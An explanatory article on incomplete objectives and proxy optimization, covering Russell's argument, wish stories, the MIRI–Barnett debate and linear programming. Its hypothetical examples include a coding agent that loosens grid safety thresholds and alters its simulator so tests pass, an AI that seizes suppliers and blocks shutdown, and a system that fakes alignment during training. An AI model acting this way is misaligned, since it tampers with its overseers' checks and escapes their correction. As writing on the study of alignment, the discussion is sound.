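# Incomplete objectives: what happens to the things an optimizer is not told to value

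## What is the argument about incomplete objectives?

An incomplete objective is a goal that names only some of the things that matter to the people who set it. Most practical goals are incomplete. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples: people care about health and count their steps, care about welfare and measure gross domestic product, and care about good research and count citations. People have sound reasons for using such goals, since the full value is often too complicated to measure and a rough target at least lets them decide something.

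The argument is that a person or machine pursuing an incomplete objective very hard will take all the resources from whatever the objective leaves out. Those things use time, money or material that could produce more of what the objective counts, so a strong optimizer will keep diverting these resources until none remain. This can happen without any malfunction or intent to harm.

### A school and its test scores

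An education ministry might rate a school by one number, the pupils' average score in reading and mathematics, and leave the head teacher free to arrange the timetable. Parents want their children to read and calculate, but also to be curious, speak well and sleep at night. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens its study of incentives with the dispute over paying teachers by test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing in favour of whatever the exams covered. A ministry might still choose the exam because, as IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* explains, a principal need only compare this year's scores with last year's, whereas a love of learning is hard to measure.

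Most of the terms used to describe this case come from a formal model of AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). An *attribute* is one aspect of the world that matters to people and that someone could in principle measure, such as reading skill or curiosity. *True utility* is a function that gives each state of the world a number for how good it is, taking all attributes into account. Nobody needs to be able to write this function down, and as Neth points out, it can include fairness, beauty or the well-being of each separate person. The *proxy* is the simpler objective that the ministry sets, here the average score. The *optimizer* is whoever or whatever changes the world to raise the proxy, which is a head teacher in this case and a computer program in others. Curiosity is an *omitted attribute* because people value it but the proxy has no term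 for it. The *feasible set* contains every state that the school's limited hours and money allow, and an attribute's *floor* is the lowest value it can take.

As an invented example, suppose the school has 20 hours a week to divide, with x hours for the tested subjects and y for everything else. The hours stand in for the attributes themselves, so the feasible set is every pair with x + y ≤ 20 and neither value below zero. True utility is √x + √y, so each extra hour on either side adds some utility, but less than the hour before it. The proxy is x alone.

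| Hours on tested subjects (the proxy) | Hours on everything else | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the starting point) | 16 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 |

The ministry's policy succeeds for the first six hours that the head teacher moves, which bring the school to ten hours of each, the best state in the feasible set. After that, the proxy keeps improving while true utility falls, which is *overoptimization*, and the proxy reaches its maximum at the worst point in the table. How much the school loses depends on the floor. If the law reserved four hours a week for art and discussion, the floor for y would be four, and the head teacher, following the same proxy, would stop at 16 and 4, where the school is no worse off than when it began.

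### Russell's statement and the steps behind it

The best-known short version of the argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In November 2014, the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which argued that the mythology around AI did more harm than the algorithms. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) was a comment in reply. Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the result very much. Russell likened this to the story of King Midas.

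In the school, n is two and k is one. Russell's wording is more careful than some later retellings. "Often" allows for exceptions. "Unconstrained" excludes any variable that a rule fixes, as the law on art and discussion did. "Extreme" can mean high as well as low. If evening study raises scores, the pupils' study hours rise to their maximum. In terms of attributes, where more is always better, the same change is described as rest falling to its minimum.

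Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps.

1. The proxy omits an attribute that people value.
2. The omitted attribute competes for resources: it uses something that could raise an attribute in the proxy instead.
3. The optimizer is strong. It finds such transfers and makes them for as long as they raise the proxy.
4. So the omitted attribute falls to its floor, or as near to it as the optimizer can push it.
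5. With that attribute at its floor, people are worse off than they were before.

Step 4 follows mathematically from steps 2 and 3, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. While any hour remains on the untested side, moving it would raise the proxy, so an optimizer that leaves it there has not finished. Step 4 does not depend on step 1, because the same thing happens to attributes that nobody values, although nobody minds losing those.

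Steps 2 and 3 are claims about the world that can be false. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that if a school could separate the teaching of basic skills from the teaching of higher-level thinking, different teachers could do them at different times of day. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores would then have no discussion time to take over for test preparation. If tired pupils do badly in exams, sleep might not compete with scores, and a strong optimizer would protect it up to a point.

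*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines an agent's strength, or optimization power, as the range of policies it can effectively search. For a trained system, this range depends on factors such as model size, training length and how finely the system can observe and act. A head teacher who controls hiring, the budget and the length of the school day as well as homework has a larger range than one who controls only homework, and can find transfers that the other would never come across. Step 4 describes where the process ends, but Neth stresses that we can't conclude anything about how soon it gets there without further assumptions about the path.

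Steps 1 and 5 concern human values. Few people would deny step 1 for any objective short enough to write down. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a system for catching errors when language models turn business problems into optimization problems. One such error is the dropped term, which removes the penalty for some behaviour. For example, a firm planning its workforce may face costs for hiring, firing and wages. If the formula leaves out the firing cost, the computed plan can dismiss people every month at no apparent expense. The ministry's objective likewise leaves out curiosity, so a plan that reduces it incurs no penalty.

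Step 5 is much easier to dispute. Neth condenses the argument to two premises, that maximizing the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum and that this is bad. He notes that the second needs its own defence, because a single state can sometimes maximize both the proxy and true utility. Suppose the parents in the school example gave the untested hours a tenth of their former weight, so that true utility were √x + 0.1√y. The school would start at 2.4 and end at about 4.5, with all its hours spent on drill. The parents would be better off even though the omitted attribute had gone to zero. "Worse off" also needs a point of comparison. In the original example, the final 4.5 is below both the starting value of 6 and the best attainable value of 6.3, but an outcome can easily fall short of the best while improving on the start.

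The argument matters for AI because developers cannot train a model on everything they want from it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how they instead train on a proxy reward made from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sees very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly once systems leave the laboratory. Neth adds that training puts heavy optimization pressure on the proxy, and that a system used worldwide can do far more damage with a bad proxy than a single person could.

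### Three kinds of proxy

The five steps apply most directly to what Neth calls a *subset proxy*, one that depends on only some of the attributes in true utility. Average test scores are a subset proxy for a good education. Some omissions are harder to spot because they concern a place or a period. Pan and colleagues describe a city that finds it too costly to monitor traffic speed on every road, so it monitors only the highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. They class this separately, as an error of scope, but it is still an omission in the sense used for the school, because traffic on local streets matters to people and has no term in the objective.

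A proxy can also name every attribute and weigh them wrongly, so adding the missing attribute to a subset proxy may not be enough to fix it. Suppose the ministry now rates the school by x + 0.9y, so that an untested hour counts nine tenths as much as a tested one. Each hour moved to the tested subjects still gains a tenth of a point, so the head teacher still puts all twenty hours there. The weights are wrong because they stay constant, while the true value of an hour of discussion rises as such hours become scarce.

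*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) has a similar example, in which an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. Its designers have trained it to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. For some ways of trading the two off, the best plan under the agent's objective is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though the objective includes satisfaction.

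A *correlated proxy* is an objective that contains nothing people value for its own sake, only a quantity that tends to go along with what they value. A ministry might count library loans because curious children borrow books. A head teacher can then raise the count by having every pupil borrow ten books on Monday and return them unread on Friday. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a traffic planner who wants short commutes maximizes the average speed of vehicles. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) expresses the general point in symbols: a positive correlation between two quantities in past outcomes does not establish that the policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. It also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimized, since that depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

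Neth points out that step 4 also applies to correlated proxies. If true utility is x and the proxy is y, then x is itself an omitted attribute, and the optimizer drives it down where the two compete for resources. This is one explanation of why a correlation can vanish once someone exploits it. Step 4 does not apply when the proxy includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights, so any loss in that case has to come from the trade-off the proxy encodes.

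### Noise and tampering are different faults

An exam can misjudge a pupil who slept badly or guessed well. The ministry can reduce this measurement noise with a longer exam or a second sitting, but neither would make the exam measure curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model distinguishes noisy measurement from no measurement. In the model, some activities can give a more precise signal than others, and an activity that nobody can measure at all is a special case.

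The distinction carries over to AI systems that learn from a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements whose scores are used to train another model. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) points out that a reward model may predict its target accurately and still yield unsatisfactory results if the target did not capture what users needed. More data of the same kind would help the model predict that target but would not bring the target closer to what users needed.

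Tampering means changing the measuring device, or what it reads, without changing the thing it is supposed to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to questions on statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Her pupils' scores no longer measured what the pupils knew. In the school that drills all day, the scores are accurate because the pupils really do read and calculate better, so an inspector who checked every exam paper would find no fraud.

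The same optimizer can both tamper with a measure and exploit an omission from its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its objective counts power outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Altering the simulator is tampering, because the tests no longer measure risk. Loosening the thresholds is closer to omission, because the shutdowns really do become rarer, but the grid loses a safety margin that the outage count doesn't include.

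## What do King Midas and other wish stories show about AI?

Of the stories of King Midas, the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice, only the Midas story directly illustrates the argument about incomplete objectives. When Russell compared his formula to the Midas story, he treated all three as versions of one old tale about getting exactly what you ask for, but the original texts describe different mistakes.

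### Midas left out food

Aristotle mentions Midas in the *Politics* when discussing whether coin is the same thing as wealth. He reports the view that it can't be, since a man may have plenty of coin and still die of hunger, like Midas, whose prayer turned everything set before him into gold. In the terms used for the school, gold is the proxy and nourishment is the omitted attribute, and gaining one directly reduces the other because the food itself turns into gold.

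Aristotle's wider argument is closer to the modern one than the fable is. He says a household needs only a limited amount of property because its purpose is to live well, while people who treat money as the goal have no point at which to stop. They use every ability to make money, including courage, which exists to inspire confidence, and medicine, which exists to produce health. They look for things to convert into money, as a strong optimizer would, whereas Midas's gift applies one fixed rule to whatever he touches, and he is horrified when it turns his food to gold.

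In Aristotle's version the wish leads to starvation, but Ovid's *Metamorphoses* has a gentler ending. Bacchus offers Midas any reward he likes for returning Silenus, the god's foster-father, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He delights in trying it on a twig, a stone, some wheat and an apple. But when he tries to eat and drink, bread hardens in his hand and wine becomes liquid gold in his mouth. He begs forgiveness, and Bacchus takes back the gift and sends him to wash it off at the source of a river near Sardis.

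Midas's loss is brief because he notices the mistake while he can still speak, and because Bacchus, the god who granted the wish, is willing to undo it. Ovid also writes that Bacchus granted the wish even though he knew, and was grieved, that Midas had chosen badly.

### The apprentice could not stop the broom

In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling*, a sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water for a bath while his master is away. The broom fills the bath, then every basin, but the apprentice has forgotten the word that turns it back into an ordinary broom. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves stand up and carry water. The flood ends only when the master comes home and sends the brooms back to their corner.

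The sorcerer's apprentice wanted a full bath and got one, but he had no way to end the task. He also cared about keeping the floor dry and did not mention it. Keeping it dry takes nothing away from a bath that is already full, so the story lacks the second step of the argument, competition for resources.

The story can be read differently if the broom is uncertain whether it has finished. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used Disney's version in a 2017 talk, with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice and a cauldron in place of the bath. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes his first diagnosis, that Mickey's objective left out other terms that Mickey cares about. His second was that a broom maximizing the probability of a full cauldron can always gain a little from another bucket, because it can never be certain the cauldron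 is full. Under that assumption there is a trade-off after all, since each bucket makes the broom slightly more certain but floods the floor further. Goethe's broom makes no such calculation, so the omission reading depends on an assumption that Soares added.

### The paw was a trap

In Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a holy man has put a spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. Mr White wishes on it for two hundred pounds to pay off his house. The next day, a representative of his son's employer tells the parents that machinery has killed their son and offers them two hundred pounds as compensation.

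The wish for money in "The Monkey's Paw" left out the son's safety. But a process aimed only at getting the money would have had no particular reason to get it through his death rather than through an inheritance or a lucky bet. The spell's maker wanted wishers to suffer, so a longer wish would still have led to whatever harm its wording allowed. The argument about incomplete objectives doesn't require such malice.

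### From magic to machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, brought these stories into the discussion of automation. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) used two of them to describe two types of decision-making machine. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions completely literally, like the monkey's paw. One that can learn is like the djinnee that a fisherman releases from a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*, because it is not obliged to make the decisions people would have made.

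Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used the apprentice to show the danger of speed. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late, just as the apprentice might drown before finding the right charm in his master's library. Wiener's next example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory combines the apprentice's mistake with Midas's, because nobody stops it in time and its objective has no term for whether anyone buys the bottles.

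In the same article, Wiener warns that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. His warning applies to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot intervene before the action is complete.

By 1964, when he published *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. Magic, he wrote, grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He read the monkey's paw as a case of omission, in which the father failed to say that the money must not come through his son's death. A machine playing a war game would likewise pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival. Incomplete purposes had done relatively little harm until then, he argued, because people had lacked the technical means to carry them out thoroughly. This is the third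 step of the argument, the strength of the optimizer, and Wiener stated it half a century before Russell's formula.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky tells a wish story without malice or magic. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is in a burning building, and you set the pump to favour futures in which she is further from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You rule out explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a Regret Button, and it strongly disfavours any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam kills you before you can reach the button, which satisfies that condition because the designers specified that the button should not be pressed, rather than that the user should have nothing to regret.

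Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". You want your mother alive, but also unburned and not traumatized, and you have views on whether the family dog may die to save her. Since nobody can foresee which of these values the pump will affect in granting the wish, no list of added conditions is ever complete.

How badly the pump behaves depends on how strongly it favours distance, as well as on what its objective leaves out. The device in effect multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by its chance of escaping a reset. Suppose, for illustration, that a firefighter would have rescued your mother with probability one in ten, while an explosion would have thrown her clear with probability one in a million. If the pump treats every place outside the building alike, the rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If it favours places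 in proportion to their distance, and the explosion throws her five times as far, the rescue is still 20,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the pump favours the greater distance by more than 100,000 to one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of failure its usual name, *perverse instantiation*, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The system satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In one of his examples, the goal is to make people smile, and the system paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The term covers more than omission, since it also applies when a system pursues a proxy. Here the proxy is smiling, which is correlated with happiness, and the system produces smiles without making people happy.

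### Would a capable machine not know what people meant?

A common objection is that a machine able to carry out such a wish could also work out what the wisher wanted. A machine that could rewire a face, for example, would know that people don't want it done.

Bostrom answered that the machine may well know what the programmers meant, but its goal is still the one they wrote down. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave the same answer in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, drew a comparison with evolution. People have learned that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraception. Ovid's Bacchus likewise understood Midas's wish but did not act on what Midas needed.

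This answer shows that a machine can understand what people want and still not do it, but it does not show that this will usually happen. It also describes programmers writing a goal by hand, in terms unconnected to what the machine knows. Developers of language models instead trained them on human writing and then trained them to follow instructions. By 2023, the better models usually did what a user meant, not just what the words literally said.

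Barnett argued that this should change minds at MIRI. He separated three tasks: getting a machine to understand human values, writing down a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and getting a machine to care about that function. He agreed that MIRI had never thought the first was the obstacle, and he left the third open. MIRI's writers had repeatedly described the second as hard because human values are complex, but Barnett said that anyone could now ask OpenAI's GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He reasoned that a model people can openly question comes close to being the value function a developer would need.

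Yudkowsky replied that putting something into a system's preferences is different from putting it into the system's predictions, and that he had always meant preferences. In his account, complexity matters because a complicated target is harder to get into the preferences than a simple one, however well the system can describe it. He allowed that having language models at the centre of AI might be slightly good news, since human sentences could then play a part in how a system thinks, but he considered the opacity of deep learning much worse news. In a foreword added to the wishes essay in May 2024, he pointed out that its central example is not an AI and that he made no claim in it about what AIs would fail to understand.

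Bensinger suggested that preferences might be harder to instil than knowledge. He wrote that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, because a mistake in reasoning about one subject tends to spoil its work in others. A system with bad values, however, can be just as good at astrophysics. Another participant, 1a3orn, objected that developers choose what training penalizes. If half the training examples reward decent behaviour, training penalizes bad behaviour as much as factual errors. Bensinger replied that a system could have an unrelated goal but believe that doing what its trainers want will help achieve it. That system would behave just as well in training, so training would never correct its goal.

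The remaining disagreement is about what good behaviour shows about motives. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training generalized well. Bensinger's imagined system could behave the same way, so ordinary good conduct cannot settle which explanation is right. In small cases, systems do fail to act on what they know. In 2023, ChatGPT often wrote rhyming verse when users asked for a poem that did not rhyme. The failure was trivial, but more understanding would not have fixed it, because ChatGPT could already tell users correctly which words rhymed.

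In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the problem mainly to training and hardly at all to how wishes are worded. They argue that developers reward behaviour, and that the drives that happen to produce it may be alien. The counterargument is that models trained on so much human writing may acquire fairly human concepts and motives from it.

Barnett has the stronger argument on the narrower point. A developer no longer has to list every value by hand, and a story in which the machine misses an obvious intention is a poor guide to current language models. But objectives can still be incomplete. A model may have learned that parents value curiosity, but if its training rewards only test scores, that information has no effect on the reward.

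### Stories as evidence

The stories show that a clear request, carried out exactly, can still have a terrible result. One coherent example, even an invented one, is enough to show that this is possible.

We can't infer from wish stories how often incomplete objectives cause harm, because writers chose the endings. "The Monkey's Paw" would not be a horror story if the man who wished for two hundred pounds had simply inherited it. The stories also don't show when such harm would occur or whether it would be permanent, since Midas recovers within a few lines in Ovid but starves in Aristotle.

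The stories also show very little about scarcity, which the argument relies on. Midas loses his bread because everything he touches turns to gold, not because anything is in short supply, and a wish for one gold bar a day would not have affected his dinner. Whether an optimizer will take everything from what it ignores depends on what its resources can produce and what it gains by moving them.

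## Why would an optimizer push an ignored variable to an extreme?

An optimizer pushes an ignored variable to an extreme when doing so increases the value of its objective and nothing makes it stop earlier. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the feasible set. The easiest shapes to reason about come from linear programming, a planning method that George Dantzig developed for the US Air Force in 1947.

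### Why the best point is at a corner

A linear program has a linear objective, so each extra unit of a variable changes the objective's value by the same amount, however much of the variable there already is. The constraints are also linear, so the feasible set has flat sides and is a polygon when there are two variables.

If you start inside the polygon and walk in a direction that raises the objective, it rises at a constant rate, so you have no reason to stop until you reach a side. The objective also changes at a constant rate along the side. If it rises in one direction, you follow the side to the corner at that end, then continue along the next side if that raises it further. If it doesn't change, every point on the side is equally good, including the corners. Either way, no point is better than the best corner. The same reasoning works with any number of variables as long as the feasible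 set is bounded.

The school's true utility was highest in the middle of a side because of diminishing returns, which a linear objective doesn't have.

At a corner, many variables are often zero. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts the economist George Stigler's search for the cheapest diet that would meet nine nutritional requirements, choosing from 77 foods. A linear program with nine requirements always has a cheapest solution that uses at most nine foods, which leaves out at least 68 of the 77. The cheapest diet, calculated in 1947, cost $39.69 a year. Stigler noted that nobody recommended his diet to anyone. Professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much, which he explained by their allowance for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. His objective had no term for any of these.

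Economists call an optimum a *corner solution* when some variable is at the limit of its allowed range. In Stigler's diet, the amount of each omitted food is at its lower limit, zero.

### Three small cases

A variable that the objective ignores completely can end up at an extreme even if the objective is not linear. Let x be the variable the objective counts and z the one it ignores. If a plan leaves z above its minimum, the optimizer can improve the plan by lowering z a little and using the freed resources to increase x, as with the school's untested hours. This exchange argument holds as long as lowering z makes room for more x.

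The optimizer will trade z for x at any rate. Even if gaining one more unit of x means giving up a thousand units of z, the trade raises the objective, because the objective doesn't include z. Diminishing returns in x don't prevent this, since even a tiny gain in x still raises the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this result for any number of attributes.

In each of the following cases, the optimizer maximizes x and neither variable can go below zero.

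| Constraints | Largest possible x | z at that point |
|---|---|---|
| x + z ≤ 10 | 10 | 0 |
| x ≤ 10 and z ≤ 10 | 10 | anything from 0 to 10 |
| x ≤ 2z and x + z ≤ 9 | 6 | 3 |

In the first case, x and z draw on one budget, so the exchange argument applies in full.

In the second, x and z have separate budgets, so the optimum doesn't determine z, and its value depends on how the optimizer works. A program that changes only what improves its score will leave z where it was. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it will return a z of either 0 or 10, although 4 would score just as well. An ignored variable can therefore reach an extreme without any benefit to the objective. This is easy to fix once someone notices, because they can choose a better z without reducing x.

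For the third case, suppose a pupil has nine hours to divide between study, x, and sleep, z, and can study for at most two hours per hour of sleep. Study is maximized by six hours of study and three of sleep. An hour less sleep would limit study to four hours, and an hour more would leave only five. The optimizer keeps some sleep because study depends on it. This point is a corner of the feasible set, but three hours is well inside the range for sleep, which runs from zero to nine. So Russell's claim about extreme values does not follow just from linear programs having solutions at corners.

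An optimizer keeps only as much of z as its objective requires, and that may be too little. The pupil's parents would presumably want more than three hours of sleep. The required amount can also fall, even to zero. If a drug let the pupil study for eight hours per hour of sleep, the best plan would be eight hours of study and one of sleep, and if study required no sleep, the pupil would get none. A stronger optimizer is more likely to find such a drug.

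The exchange argument therefore works only if x and z share a constraint, reducing z allows more x, and more x always counts as an improvement. Whether real resources are shared in this way is an empirical question.

### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig had recently joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and decided to let its IBM 701 computer choose his meals. He described what happened in a 1990 essay, "The Diet Problem", which Conversable Economist quotes at length.

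Dantzig limited himself to fewer than 1,500 calories a day and set out to feel as full as possible. He measured fullness by the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He entered data for more than 500 foods and told his wife, Anne, to cook whatever the computer chose.

The first menu was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data gave vinegar a water content of zero, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit the broth out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes a day, which he described as the origin of upper bounds on variables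 in linear programming.

The third menu called for two pounds of bran a day. Anne thought this would put him in hospital, so he capped the bran as well. The fourth menu was almost the same as the third, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne then took over and designed her own diet for him, using some good ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds on it.

The exact quantities may be unreliable. In Irv Lustig's interview *George Dantzig*, Dantzig remembered a couple of gallons of vinegar and a limit of two bouillon cubes, though he again said the menu had 200 cubes.

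The vinegar came from a mistake in the data, which the correct water content would have fixed. But the bouillon cubes could have appeared even with accurate data, because neither the objective nor the constraints included safety from too much salt. Giving up this omitted attribute allowed more dry weight within the calorie limit, just as giving up z allowed more x.

Each of Dantzig's limits applied to one food and left the objective unchanged, so when he capped the bran, the optimum moved to the nearest substitute. With 500 foods, this could have continued for a long time. A limit on salt would have excluded many bad menus at once, but he learned that he needed one only by tasting the result. He could learn this way because he saw each menu before he ate it and could easily add a bound and run the program again.

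### Does a target remove the problem?

In Dantzig's program, more dry weight was always better. Suppose instead that the objective is to make x exactly 5, subject to x + z ≤ 10. Then every value of z from 0 to 5 is equally good. The exchange argument no longer applies, because lowering z only makes room for a larger x, which would not improve the objective.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that uncertainty can bring the problem back. He imagines an AI that makes widgets. Its options include making 10 widgets by conventional production, 15 by a more efficient method, and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. An AI that maximizes widgets does best by taking over the world, while one that aims for exactly 15 seems to need only the efficient method.

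But events outside the AI's control make its output vary. Armstrong supposes that the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score is then:

−(average of v − 15)² − (variance of v)

Competent management can bring the average to 15 and the first term to zero, but the second term is zero only if output never varies. A factory that makes 14, 15 or 16 widgets with equal probability averages 15, but its expected score is −2/3. The AI can raise that score by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might get in its way. It no longer needs an extreme number of widgets, but it benefits from extremely low variance. Armstrong adds that the score does not have to use a square, because any score that peaks at 15 penalizes spread around 15.

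The same thing can happen with x = 5 and x + z ≤ 10. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of failing, and each unit moved from z into a reserve halves this chance. The first unit raises the probability of success from 90% to 95%, and all five raise it to about 99.7%. The fifth unit adds only 0.3 percentage points, but that is still a gain, so the optimizer moves it too and z falls to zero.

An obvious fix is to require only a fixed probability of success. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* argues that this may not work because a machine could never be fully certain that it had reached the required probability, so it would keep checking. This objection assumes that the machine must be certain it has reached the threshold. A program that halts when its own estimate reaches 99% doesn't have to check the estimate. But it would accept any plan that passes 99%, and a plan to seize every supplier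 could pass as easily as a modest one. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists as an open research question how to ask a machine for ten paperclips without it devoting the universe to slightly improving its odds of success.

A target has one advantage over maximization: it limits how much an extreme plan can gain. The factory's expected score can't rise above zero, so extra control can add at most 2/3. If the objective also subtracted one point for seizing a supplier, the AI would leave suppliers alone. The same penalty wouldn't deter an AI that could gain 10⁶⁰ widgets by ignoring it.

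*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the complex and often inconsistent values of living things help make them robust, because competing concerns tend to moderate a solution that is extreme by one criterion. It also argues that an intelligence flexible enough to cope with a complex environment could not have a single rigid goal that determines all its decisions.

Competing values can restrain an optimizer, but they don't protect an attribute that none of them covers. Even an attribute with its own term in the objective can be sacrificed completely, as customer satisfaction was in the restaurant example. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves a general result behind that example. For any point in a bounded feasible set where no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective that rewards every attribute has its maximum there, however bad people think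 that point is. The theorem shows that such objectives exist, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

### Would an uncertain optimizer hold back?

In Armstrong's example, uncertainty leads the AI to take more control. The online essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that uncertainty would usually have the opposite effect on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. It says Russell's claim holds only if the optimizer knows its environment perfectly. Dantzig saw a similar weakness in his own field, telling Lustig that planning models assume precise knowledge that nobody has and that real plans should hedge.

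In the essay's example, an AI maximizes paperclips and can use the whole solar system to make them. Unknown physics might make this a poor plan, or a hostile civilization might detect the power output and destroy the AI. According to the essay, a very intelligent system would probably put learning first, use only resources it is sure it can spare, and avoid steps it can't reverse.

A commenter replied that this did not answer a straightforward result in optimization theory. The essay's author responded that standard methods assume the optimizer can set its variables to any values, whatever values they had before. In the real world, some changes are permanent. If a black hole swallowed the Earth, nobody could restore it. The author therefore argued that an AI would do better to model its options than to try out extreme states. The author suspected that extreme states are more often irreversible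 than moderate ones, but admitted that this was the vaguest part of the argument.

Hedging weakens the exchange argument, because a variable that seems useless now may matter later. Suppose, in the earlier case where x + z ≤ 10, that there is some chance all of x will be lost unless at least one unit of z remains. If the optimizer keeps one unit of z, it is guaranteed 9 units of x. If it keeps none, it gets either 10 or nothing. Keeping the unit is better only if the chance of loss is above 10%, and even then the optimizer has no reason to keep a second one.

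The essay similarly concedes that killing everyone would not necessarily be irreversible, because an AI could store human DNA in case it ever needed us again. The author therefore doubts that caution makes human survival any more likely, and expects the AI to fill the universe with paperclips eventually.

Other replies questioned whether a cautious AI would behave moderately even at first. One commenter suggested that the AI might use a large part of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope to learn about remote dangers, while making sure that nobody could shut it down. The same commenter argued that fear of hostile observers gives little guidance, because anyone can justify any action by imagining a powerful observer who would punish every other action. The AI could also gain unbreakable control of the Earth without killing anyone, and decide later whether it needed people. Caution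 about irreversible steps would not prevent this, because such control keeps the AI's options open and is not extreme by cosmic standards.

Another commenter proposed limiting the objective in time. Developers would divide work into short tasks, such as planning a factory's layout, and clear the system's memory after each one. A system whose objective covers only the current task would gain nothing from resources that would be useful only after that task. A sceptic replied that much valuable work may not divide this way, and that the limit might not last if it made systems less capable.

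One participant expected cautious AIs to lose to a reckless competitor unless they were strong enough to defend everyone against it, because the reckless AI would not stop to work out how to act safely.

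## When does an omission cost an unlimited amount?

Leaving an attribute out of an objective can cause unlimited loss only if the attribute can keep falling and the optimizer's gains in exchange eventually stop making up for the fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this into a theorem. It addresses how much people lose when the ignored variables end up at the extreme values Russell described. That loss depends partly on how low those variables can go.

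### The model

A state, s, is a list of L attribute values, two in the school's case. True utility, U, is continuous, so it has no sudden jumps. It is also strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing one attribute while the others stay the same always raises U.

A second function, C, represents limited resources. It is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state s is within the resource limit if C(s) ≤ 0. For the school, C(s) = x + y − 20. The feasible set contains every state within the resource limit in which no attribute is below its floor.

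The floors stand for limits that come from outside the system. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests changes in users' behaviour and regulation as examples. A video site, for example, can make its users only so unhappy before they leave.

The proxy depends on J of the L attributes, where J < L, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those J. The optimizer moves the state continuously from its starting point and never leaves the feasible set. It can take any such route at any speed, provided that the proxy eventually gets arbitrarily close to its supremum (its least upper bound over the feasible set), or grows without limit if it has no upper bound.

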